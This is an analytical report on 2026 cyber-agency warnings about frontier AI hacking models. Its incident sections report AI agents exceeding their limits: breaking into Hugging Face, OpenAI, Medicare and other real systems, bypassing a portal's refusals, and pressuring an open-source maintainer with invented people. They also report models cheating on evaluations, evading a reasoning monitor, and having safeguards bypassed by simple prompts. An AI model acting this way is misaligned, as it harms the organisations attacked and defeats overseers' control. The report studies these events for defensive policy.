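An executive order in early June had already set up a way for developers to voluntarily offer new models to the US government for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a classified threshold determines which models this covers. A 30-day delay is significant for a British or Australian agency because OpenAI took only about three weeks to release a model that roughly matched Mythos Preview on AISI's expert tasks.

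The effect became visible in September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that the company had never bypassed AISI before. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a senior official explained the White House's request to withhold new models from British testers by saying that American systems had to be secure before partners got them. But ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* quoted a Cabinet Office spokesperson as saying that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release that same week.

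By 11 October the White House had dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report that Reuters summarised in The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Butcher credits lobbying by Narayan. The reversal settled the immediate dispute but gave AISI no right to the models. In November the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan said the United States should not have withheld Mythos from its Five Eyes partners, as HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia* reported.

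Washington has reasonable grounds for caution. Every additional government that holds a dangerous model is another place from which somebody could steal or misuse it, and the White House has a duty to protect American networks. But the Five Eyes agencies ask companies in all five countries to act on their joint advice, and they will find it harder to explain that advice if only one government has seen the model behind it.

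### Alarm does not simply follow access

New Zealand is a possible example of hands-on experience making an agency more alarmed. In *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence*, an advisory published after Anthropic's announcement, the country's NCSC wrote that "Anthropic says" Mythos Preview could turn zero-days into working exploits. By 23 June the agency was using frontier models itself and described their abilities without attributing the claim. However, AISI and others had published a good deal in the meantime, so the agency might have dropped the attribution even if it had never used a model.

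In Australia, by contrast, ASD gave its most demanding advice, to patch every day, before Australian agencies had access to Mythos Preview. Its August guidance for boards was less strict about patching, and came after the government had gained access and then lost at least some of it. In the United States, the NSA and CISA had very different access in April but signed the same statement in June.

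Access does seem to make warnings more precise, at least when the testers publish. Haigh could list the limits of Zero Energy because AISI had run the test and described its mistakes. ASD could tell Australians in April that AISI's simulated network had no defenders, although ASD had not run the test. One government's published test was more useful to the others than private access that none of them wrote about.

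### Agencies outside the Five Eyes

The six signatories of the June statement are not independent sources, because they share intelligence and several of them relied on the same tests and the same company. Agencies outside the alliance could provide a better check. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) belongs to the interior ministry, France's ANSSI works under the prime minister, and Singapore's Cyber Security Agency is part of the prime minister's office. None of the three is a branch of a foreign intelligence service. Japan's National Cybersecurity Office and India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, are also in civilian parts of government.

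Access for agencies outside the Five Eyes is harder to trace. Libatique reports that Anthropic's June expansion was understood to include members of NATO and the European Union, but the company did not publish a full list. The suspension eight days later applied equally to Germans, Japanese, Singaporeans and Australians. If the BSI or ANSSI ran a model on its own systems and reached the Five Eyes' conclusions, that would independently confirm them, but a warning that cited Anthropic and AISI would add an endorsement without new evidence.

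France has since sought firmer terms. In November it joined Canada, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands in a declaration that ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, also signed. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the companies promised to allow some independent testing and give early warnings. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, and nobody had explained how the signatories would enforce the promises.

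China's emergency response centre, CNCERT, depends less on American companies. The Chinese security firm 360 claims significant progress with its own system for finding vulnerabilities, according to Tuncdogan. A CNCERT warning based on that claim would have the same weakness as a Western warning based on Anthropic's claims, because 360 also sells security products.

### Are the agencies advertising for AI companies?

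When a government agency repeats a company's claim that its product is too dangerous to sell, it gives the company a valuable endorsement. Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cyber security centre, described the model largely through what "Anthropic reports". It also dated the model's release to select partners to 14 April, a week after Anthropic had announced it. New Zealand's advisory went further and compared products, saying that other frontier models could find flaws but that creating a working exploit with them was not automated. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon weakened that distinction.

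Agencies also have a motive to stay on good terms with developers. ASD publicly welcomed Anthropic's decision to admit Australia to Project Glasswing. An agency that depends on a company's goodwill for access to new models may hesitate to call the company's latest announcement exaggerated, even if nobody asks it to keep quiet.

The agencies usually attributed the claims, and several told organisations that they did not need the most advanced model. This is a fair defence of the agencies' intentions, but it is weaker evidence that the claims were true.

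The NSA's reported behaviour is more persuasive. Its parent department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and had good reason to belittle the company's products, yet the NSA apparently wanted the model anyway. However, the evidence comes from unnamed sources, and Axios could not establish what the NSA was doing with the model. The agency may only have been checking whether the claims were true.

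An agency could settle much of this with a blind comparison. It could give Mythos, a cheaper model and an ordinary scanning tool the same 50 government programs and the same budget. Engineers who did not know which tool had written each report would then confirm or reject each reported flaw, and the agency would publish the totals. Tuncdogan makes a similar proposal that British organisations run commercial and domestic tools side by side and share the results with the NCSC and AISI.

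Suppose Mythos found 40 real flaws and the cheap model found 35. That would weaken Anthropic's claim to have a uniquely dangerous product but strengthen the agencies' warning, because attackers could do nearly as much with a model anyone can get. Agencies can therefore be at fault for promoting a product and still be right about the danger.

The law firm HSF Kramer takes a middle position. It tells Australian clients to prepare for faster attacks, but not to let hype distract them from stolen passwords and deception, which it says most attackers still use. The firm sells cyber advice too, but its argument doesn't depend on any particular model being exceptional.

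### Can an agency that hacks be open about flaws?

ASD, GCHQ and the NSA protect computers and also break into them. When one of these agencies finds a vulnerability in widely used software, it can tell the supplier, who will write a patch for everyone. Or it can keep the flaw secret and use it to spy on a foreign government, which leaves its own citizens exposed to anyone else who finds it.

An agency that finds a software flaw can be strongly tempted to keep it secret. Tuncdogan writes that exploits for unknown browser flaws can cost from a few hundred thousand to several million dollars, and cites research by RAND, an American policy institute, which found that zero-day exploits stay useful for an average of 6.9 years after they are privately discovered. The best-known example of the danger of secrecy is WannaCry, a program that criminals released in 2017. It used a leaked NSA exploit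 for Windows and disrupted hospitals across Britain. Microsoft had issued a patch two months earlier, but the NSA had reportedly known of the flaw for years before that.

AI could make the conflict worse by giving these agencies far more flaws to choose from. In June, NewMaxx's post *NSA using Claude Mythos for ‘offensive cyber operations,’ report claims* (2026) passed on an allegation that the NSA was using Claude Mythos for attacks and that Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. The post contains only a headline and links, so it is weak evidence. The allegation is still plausible enough that a confirmation or denial would be useful, because Axios had reported only that other organisations mainly used the model to check their own networks.

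But AI also makes hoarding flaws less attractive. Suppose, using rates invented for illustration, that somebody else has a 5% chance each year of discovering a secret flaw. The chance that it stays secret for three years is 0.95³, or about 86%. If cheap AI models raise the yearly chance of discovery to 40%, the figure falls to 0.6³, or about 22%. An agency that believes its own warnings about AI should expect others to find its secret flaws sooner, and should disclose more of them.

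The American, British and Australian governments have all published principles for deciding when to disclose security flaws, which favour disclosure in most cases. Offensive operations can also serve defensive purposes. The Australian Signals Directorate says its operations in 2024–25 dismantled online infrastructure belonging to criminals who targeted Australians. An agency that watches hostile hackers abroad may also notice a new method before any victim does, while a purely civilian agency would have to wait for others to report it.

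An agency can issue a general public warning whether it discloses a flaw or keeps it secret. It can sincerely tell a hospital to install patches within three days while keeping one flaw secret, because the advice reveals nothing about that flaw. Installing the patches will protect the hospital against the flaws they fix, but not against the secret one. The agency's double role is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that its technical alerts are complete than to doubt its warning about AI.

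An agency's published principles do not show how often it makes exceptions. Each year, ASD could publish how many unknown flaws it found with AI, how many it reported to suppliers and how quickly, without naming any product. The Inspector-General could confirm the totals. If ASD found ten times as many flaws but reported the same number, Australians would have good reason to think it was keeping more of them for itself.

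## Whether test results carry over to real networks

The warnings depend on the assumption that a model that completes a simulated attack could do comparable harm to a working organisation. For the clinic with the faulty booking page, this means that a model able to reach the patient records on a copy of the network could also reach them on the real one before anybody stopped it, and that whoever ran the model could then steal the records or shut the clinic down.

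AISI said it was unclear how the models' abilities would work against real systems, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. Better evidence came in July, when developers and testers began to disclose that AI agents in their own tests had broken into real organisations that nobody had asked them to attack.

### What a range leaves out and what it may understate

Besides having no defenders, the ranges did not penalise a model for setting off alerts, as AISI noted in July. Penalties change how an attacker has to behave. At a well-run clinic, a thousand failed logins in a minute would lock the accounts and alert an administrator. In a range without penalties, they only use up tokens, so the model can keep trying.

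A range is also a single network, built by one team at one time. A real clinic may have a ten-year-old X-ray server that staff are afraid to change and a payroll system that another company runs. This variety can confuse a model, but it also creates weak spots that people forget about.

Cheating is another reason for caution. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds a shortcut to the answer gets credit for a skill it has not shown, so its score may overstate what it could do elsewhere. However, intruders also look for shortcuts, and in the worst incident of the year a model cheated by carrying out a break-in.

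Other features of the tests, such as limits on computing power, make the models look weaker than they could be when used by an attacker. For one estimate of progress, AISI capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used about 29 times as many. An attacker could also build a harness for one kind of target or have an expert step in whenever the model got stuck, and a range that counts only unaided runs doesn't measure the effect of either.

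Nobody knows how large any of these effects is, so it's impossible to tell by reasoning alone whether the tests overstate or understate the danger.

### Agents on live systems

| Systems the agents reached | Safeguards | Who noticed, and when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face and OpenAI's own research systems, July | Off | Hugging Face, within days; OpenAI, on 19 July |
| Three organisations, during Anthropic's tests from April on | Off, apart from the models' safety training | Anthropic, in a review in late July |
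| Open-source projects and their maintainers, during AISI's tests in July | Misuse filters off | AISI, after up to three days |
| An Australian Medicare statistics portal, June | Unclear | OpenAI, after 54 days |

*ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, an article on the Ukrainian news site bzh.life, also mentions that Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a test in May. The article gives too little detail to show how those companies defended themselves.

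### Companies with a security team

The break-in at Hugging Face is the closest thing so far to a test against a defended company. OpenAI was running its models on a hacking benchmark of 898 tasks, 198 of which they had never solved. It had switched off the models' safeguards and was not running the software that monitors their reasoning, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents that were stuck looked for answers on the internet. They eventually ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took some private data.

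Hugging Face detected the agents through monitoring software that uses a language model to sort security signals. A combination of several signals revealed the intrusion, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company found no sign that the agents had tampered with the models and datasets it hosts for the public. But the agents had been active for about four and a half days before the security team cut off their access on 13 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, noted that each early probe looked too minor to escalate.

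Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that the response was slower over the weekend, when the agents spread through several groups of servers. The defenders stopped the intrusion, but a gang that wanted to destroy data would probably have had time to do it before then.

The safeguards on commercial frontier models also hindered the investigation, a problem that no cyber range simulates. When Hugging Face gave these models records of the attack to analyze, the safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The attackers' models had no such restrictions. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers.

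The other defended network in this incident was OpenAI's own, and its defenders did worse. In late May, an internal team saw an agent communicating with others and reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out a shared system. The security team closed one route the agents had used and rebuilt the system, but by 8 July the agents were back on the internet. The people leading the response did not know what the other team had seen in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several such signs.

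The agents then gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters before an alert on 19 July led to a proper investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, pointed out that OpenAI discovered its role when it asked for some login credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been.

In its first account of the incident, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the results imply that "theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings". This is correct as a claim about what is possible, and the evidence doesn't come only from OpenAI. Hugging Face had publicly blamed an autonomous AI agent system on 16 July, before either company knew whose it was. The agents also found new flaws without access to Hugging Face's source code, whereas Anthropic's model had been able to read source code in many of its searches in April.

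It is harder to say how often such an attack would succeed. The agents that drove the incident used what OpenAI called an "incredibly large amount of reasoning effort", which a criminal would have to pay for. Agents on separate tasks also shared their discoveries on an improvised message board, a kind of collaboration that AISI's ranges don't normally measure. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% came from the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. An attacker would not need such an accident to start an attack, because they could instruct the agents to carry one out.

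Outsiders have checked only part of this account. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their analysis therefore doesn't cover the missed signs in May and June, or most of the week in which the agents went back into OpenAI's own network.

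### Organisations that did not notice

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look through 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, its models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake left them online. The models had their usual safety training but not the filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds to public versions.

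The models got in through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords, without using any new or complex flaws. Anthropic could at first contact only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

The harm differed from case to case. At one company, a model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another incident, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems in about an hour before the package registry's automatic security checks removed it. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials it collected there to go further into that company's systems. In the third incident, the model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one, and stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

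One success among 9,000 targets isn't a success rate, because the model was searching for any target it could get into and stopped after finding one. An attacker who doesn't care whom they hit can work the same way. A clinic's risk from this kind of attack depends less on how good the best model is than on whether the clinic is among the easiest targets.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. In January 2026, three months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into real systems. The released version of Opus 4.6 never completed AISI's simulated 32-step network. Failing the simulation is therefore not a sign that a model is safe. A model that fails it can still break into a real organisation, presumably because some organisations are easier to break into than the simulation is to complete.

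The Australian case supports the same conclusion. On 18 June an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines for an internal evaluation, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. When the Medicare portal refused some of its requests, the agent got around the restrictions, opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. The portal held statistics on the use of medical services, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

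The government did not notice the intrusion, although its cyber agency had been warning businesses about such models since April. OpenAI found the activity on 11 August and emailed a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September. ASD heard about it five days later. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the investigation would examine why government systems had missed the intrusion. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts showing delays and worries in Canberra.

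A test range with no defenders looks less artificial than it did in April, because real defenders may not stop an attack in the time a test run takes. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took about 15 hours. Hugging Face noticed its intruders but needed days to shut the agents out, and at least three other organisations noticed nothing.

But these cases are not a fair sample, because they became public when an agent got in. If another organisation's defences blocked an agent in the same tests, there was no break-in to disclose. The incidents show that such intrusions can happen, but they are very weak evidence of how often the same models would succeed against ordinary companies.

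### When people were the defence

AISI's tests in July provide some evidence about failed attempts. AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times with seven models, with the filters turned off and internet access deliberately turned on. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most of the 19 were part of one long effort by one agent, so they shouldn't be counted as separate attacks.

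In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and made up people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. Someone else was suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but it wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on "human vigilance".

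In this case a real person, the maintainer, was the obstacle, even though Zero Energy's lack of staff to deceive would seem to make a range harder to attack than a real company. But this was only one maintainer, and an agent that can write to a thousand needs only one of them to reply carelessly.

AISI's own defences did less well. The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI had no system for watching the test as it ran, so the alarm came only on 28 July, from general network monitoring. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alarm.

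### "Normal deployment conditions"

ASD told Australians on 24 July that the OpenAI test did not reflect normal deployment conditions, because OpenAI had switched off the safeguards. The later reports support this. In a test OpenAI built after the incident, its models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. OpenAI also estimated that its monitoring, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

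Anthropic tested its safeguards against its three main incidents and found that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked all of them. Monitoring had mixed results. New software that reads a model's reasoning afterward would have missed the malicious package, because the model's reasoning led the software to treat everything as a simulation.

Anthropic also withdrew part of its July statement that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. When its researchers replayed the Mythos 5 case with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

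So ASD was right about the facts, but the premise is about a model's ability to attack, and safeguards affect only whether it uses that ability. A model that breaks into a company with its filters off has that ability, and anyone who obtains a similar model without filters will have it too.

The phrase also reflects the customer's point of view. Hugging Face was a bystander to someone else's test. Running a new model with reduced safeguards was a normal part of a developer's work, but a company on the internet can't rely on safeguards that someone else may have switched off. AISI drew a similar lesson, writing that harm may come from capable agents in internal research as well as from deliberate misuse of public models.

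The Medicare intrusion happened before ASD wrote its note, but ASD did not learn of it until September, so the note was fair given what the agency knew. The case still weakens the note's reassurance, because the agent was doing an ordinary office task, looking up figures, and nobody had asked it to hack anything. Anthropic considers the behaviour in its own incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack, but at OpenAI an agent broke in without that instruction.

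It was still an internal evaluation, not customer use. If OpenAI had its normal safeguards on, ASD's reassurance was wrong for this kind of task. If the safeguards were off, the reassurance still holds, but it has to cover ordinary research as well as hacking tests. OpenAI could settle this by publishing how it had set up the agent.

### A test with defenders

None of AISI's best-known tests in 2026 put a model up against people trying to stop it. Zero Energy came closest, with automated protection on its computers but no security team. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI also tried models on its own working cloud systems, but the models were looking for configuration mistakes on AISI's behalf, and nobody was resisting them. AISI had not announced a trial with active defenders on its blog by late October.

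A trial that could settle whether test results carry over to real networks would need many networks more than many runs. For example, 20 organisations, including hospitals, councils and manufacturers, could let a tester copy their networks and seal the copies off from the internet. Each organisation's own security staff would watch the copy alongside their usual work, without knowing when an attack would come. The AI agent would start outside the network with a fixed budget. It would succeed if it reached a harm that everyone had defined beforehand, such as being able to read every patient record, before the staff shut it out. Skilled human testers would attempt the same attack on fresh copies, first without the model and then with it. The tester would also repeat some attacks with the monitoring switched off to find out how much the defenders contribute.

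If the agent succeeded on 12 of the 20 networks, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on networks of this kind would run from about 39% to 78%, and a board would have good reason to act quickly. If it failed on all 20, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, because an agent that succeeds 14% of the time would fail 20 times in a row in about 5% of such tests (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). That result would reassure a single clinic much more than a government with thousands of clinics.

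Comparing the agent with human testers is just as important. If the testers got in as often as the agent did, the networks were already weak, and AI mainly makes attacks cheaper. The median successful runs on Zero Energy cost less than $500 each, so attackers could afford to try organisations that were never worth a skilled person's time.

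## How soon hostile actors have the same capability

In June, the Five Eyes agencies wrote of months instead of years. They might have meant the time until a developer builds a better model, until anyone can download a comparable one, or until attackers use such a model effectively. The difference matters because a model that only its developer can use is no help to attackers. The three events needn't happen in that order. Attackers can steal access to an unpublished model, and they can leave a free one alone for a year because their old methods still work.

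### The next model

Better models have arrived every few months. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra less than five months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to Infosecurity Magazine, AISI saw "a rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026" in the Zero Energy results.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, has measured the trend over a longer period. It used 291 tasks and ten security professionals to estimate how long a task models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a human needs for it. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that this task length has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. The best models in the study, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, managed tasks that take an expert about three hours. If the agencies meant the wait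 for a better model, they were right to say months, but models had already been improving at that pace for two years before the warning.

### The lag of open-weight models

Open-weight models suit attackers because the developer cannot monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts two leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones. For models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

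AISI gave each model 70 single tasks. A technically minded beginner could solve the 18 easiest, while the eight hardest need more than ten years' experience. A model had five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI then looked for an older closed model with about the same success rate and counted the months between the two release dates. It made the same comparison on The Last Ones, the 32-step company network, using the average number of steps each model completed in ten runs.

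| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model for comparison | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, about equal | 4 months |
| Single tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, about equal | 5 months |
| The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5, about equal | Just under 7 months |
| The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did better | At least 7 months |

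DeepSeek V4-Pro's result on the range doesn't quite fit AISI's headline figure. The model did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models for hacking, so the true lag may be well over seven months. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than single tasks. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. But whole attacks are a greater threat to a clinic than single tasks, and the open models were further behind on them.

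AISI thinks its setup slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune anything to improve their performance. Safeguards hardly affected the results. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and AISI got around this by asking again.

Other estimates are similar. Lyptus Research puts open models about 5.7 months behind. By its measure, the length of the tasks that models can handle also doubles every 5.7 months, so an open model can handle tasks about half as long as those the best closed model of the same date can. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates a lag of 6 to 7 months for the newer GLM-5.3, using an index from the research group Epoch AI.

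In April, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) warned against counting on a lag of many months. This went somewhat beyond the evidence at the time, because AISI's figure for 2025 was 6 to 10 months, which most people would call many. By July the warning looked better supported. It also covers more than AISI measured, since AISI compared models with one another, while ASD was writing about people, who may get hold of a closed model. A clinic that needs a year to replace its booking software would not have enough time with a lag of either four or ten months.

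### Catching up with Mythos Preview

The closed models in AISI's comparison date from February 2026 or earlier. AISI warned that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The next two Chinese models provide some evidence on this.

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its parameters by 27 July. AISI tested it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing centre. CAISI reports that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten runs, less than four months after Anthropic announced the first model to complete it. The 95% interval for one success in ten is about 2% to 40%, which overlaps with the interval for Mythos Preview's three in ten. However, Kimi K3 reached only step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models.

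In the same joint evaluation, the open model Kimi K3 was far behind the best closed models at writing exploits, though it had just about caught up on another kind of test. On ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks by CAISI's count, the best closed models got their own code to run on the target in 20 tasks on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 by mid-September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that the model, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete exploits by itself. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it competes with Z.ai and had said in April that such models would spread. But it gains little by announcing that a free product now resembles its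 most exclusive one. Fasano and colleagues note that CAISI had also examined GLM-5.3 and ranked it first among open-weight models for cyber capability.

Barry's estimate is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's claim. Six to seven months before mid-September is February or March, when nobody outside Anthropic and its partners had heard of Mythos Preview. Both could be right if GLM-5.3 can build some complete exploits but is weaker overall. Irregular's test results were also mixed. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model succeeded at multi-stage attacks but broke its instructions in separate evaluations. The cheating therefore doesn't invalidate the attack results, but it's a reason to be careful with the model's other scores.

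### Cheap runs, harnesses and stolen keys

An attacker can partly make up for having a weaker model by letting it use more tokens. When Lyptus Research raised GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from two million tokens to ten million, the length of task the model could handle rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That is about 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at the recent pace. If an open model gained as much from a fivefold increase in its budget, it would overtake a closed model that was 5.7 months ahead but had the smaller budget.

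Open models are also cheap enough to make this practical. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. Extra runs don't always help, since GLM-5.2 stalled around step 11 of The Last Ones despite a large budget. But an attacker looking for any clinic with a weak password would probably prefer 70 mediocre attempts to one good one.

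Harnesses narrow the gap further. The one that worried agencies most in late 2026 was ARTEX, a free tool for penetration testing (trying to break into a system with its owner's permission). A developer who calls himself Autumn-27 released it in July. According to Shivam's *ARTEX explained*, the operator types in a target and a goal in ordinary language. ARTEX splits the goal into smaller tasks, gives them to AI agents that use existing security tools, and chooses the next step from the results. It has no model of its own and connects to whichever one the operator selects. Against the clinic, one agent might list every web address the clinic uses, another might try common passwords, and a third might notice the patient number at the end of an address and change it.

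The FBI found mostly Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, in the attacker-controlled ARTEX installations it examined, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. The bureau said attackers chose these models because they balance ability with low cost and apparently comply when the user calls the attack a penetration test. So most of these attackers found a cheap model good enough and did not wait for an open one as good as Mythos Preview.

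Other attackers don't rely on open models. Between 3 October and 5 November, decoy computers that Amazon runs to record attacks captured a campaign to steal the keys that customers use to pay for AI models. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that the thieves used the stolen keys to run the models that searched for more keys. The NCSC has also found attackers buying access from illegal resellers. These attackers don't have to wait for open-weight models to catch up. They can use a closed model as soon as its developer sells it to anyone, although they still have to get past its safeguards.

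### What states and criminals have done with AI

In October 2025 the NCSC wrote in its annual review that hackers linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were using language models, for example to evade detection, as The Independent's *China and Russia posing 'significant threat' to UK after record online attacks* reported. The models only assisted the hackers in those cases, but a month later Anthropic disclosed a campaign in which it said AI had done most of the work. Anthropic said that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 organisations and had got into a few of them.

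Critics said Anthropic had not published enough detail for other experts to check its claims, according to *November cyber roundup foreign and AI threats grow*, a digest from ICAEW, a British accountants' institute. Many also thought the technology was too unwieldy for automated attacks, and a Google paper had recently concluded that existing tools were not very successful. Anthropic conceded that Claude had made up usernames and passwords and presented public information as stolen secrets.

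The complaint about missing detail is still valid, but later evidence has weakened the broader doubt that AI agents are too clumsy to attack anyone. Google has since reported an exploit that attackers developed with AI. This is close to the danger the agencies have described since April, though one exploit is not enough to tell how common this is. The attacks with ARTEX are better documented because several companies and a police force have investigated them. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* lists four cases.

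| Attacker | Targets | Known result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Storm-0940, a group Microsoft links to China | More than 2,250 customers reached through ConnectWise, a software supplier | At least 162 compromised |
| A Chinese-speaking attacker, also using Claude Code | Three South Korean banks | Personal data of about 67,000 people exposed |
| A South Korean gang | More than 90 organisations | About 8.2 million records stolen; seven arrests |
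| Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group | More than 200 organisations in 14 countries | At least nine compromised |

Some reports confuse attempts with successes. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the ConnectWise attack gave access to the 2,250 customers, but NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* refers to attempted sign-ins. The 162 confirmed victims are about 7% of those customers. For Vapor Panda, The Vanguard USA reports about 140 breached targets, while iAfrica reports nine.

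The attacks did real harm even if the lower figures are right. The FBI says that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, and that ARTEX lets people with little skill attack many organisations at once. But a state espionage group already had many ways to break into companies before July, and without a comparison nobody can say how many of these victims the same attackers would have reached with older tools.

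### The NCSC's alert of November 2026

On 24 November Britain's NCSC published its own account, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. According to the Brazilian newspaper O Liberal, the agency said it had seen a significant rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, and that organisations in various sectors had reported incidents, some of which took services offline or let attackers into systems. The attackers were using ARTEX and similar tools, including one called Cairn, with cheap open models or resold access.

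The NCSC found no new vulnerabilities in these attacks, and the attackers were not exploiting known ones either, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. Security staff use "known vulnerability" to mean a published flaw in a named product, usually with a patch. The NCSC was describing default or leaked passwords, badly configured systems, and weaknesses in the interfaces through which programs exchange data. Each of these belongs to one organisation, so no supplier can issue a patch for it. The clinic's missing check on patient numbers is a similar mistake. Any competent tester would recognise it, but it is in no database of flaws and survived for years because nobody looked. The NCSC warned that tools can now find such weaknesses within minutes, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*,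 which cites TechCrunch.

The NCSC said the change was in the speed and persistence of attacks at low cost. A human intruder who finds nothing at a clinic after an hour will probably try somewhere else, but an agent that costs about a dollar to run can continue all night and come back the next day.

This is some of the best evidence any of the agencies offered in 2026 about hostile use because, unlike the June statement, it draws on incidents that victims reported. But the NCSC gave no count beyond several incidents, and no figure for the months before September. Its latest annual report won't fill the gap, since the year it covers ended on 31 August, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. The security firm Infrawatch found 8,105 computers running such software, but that number doesn't measure attacks either, since some of the computers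 presumably belong to people testing their own systems.

### April plus four to seven months

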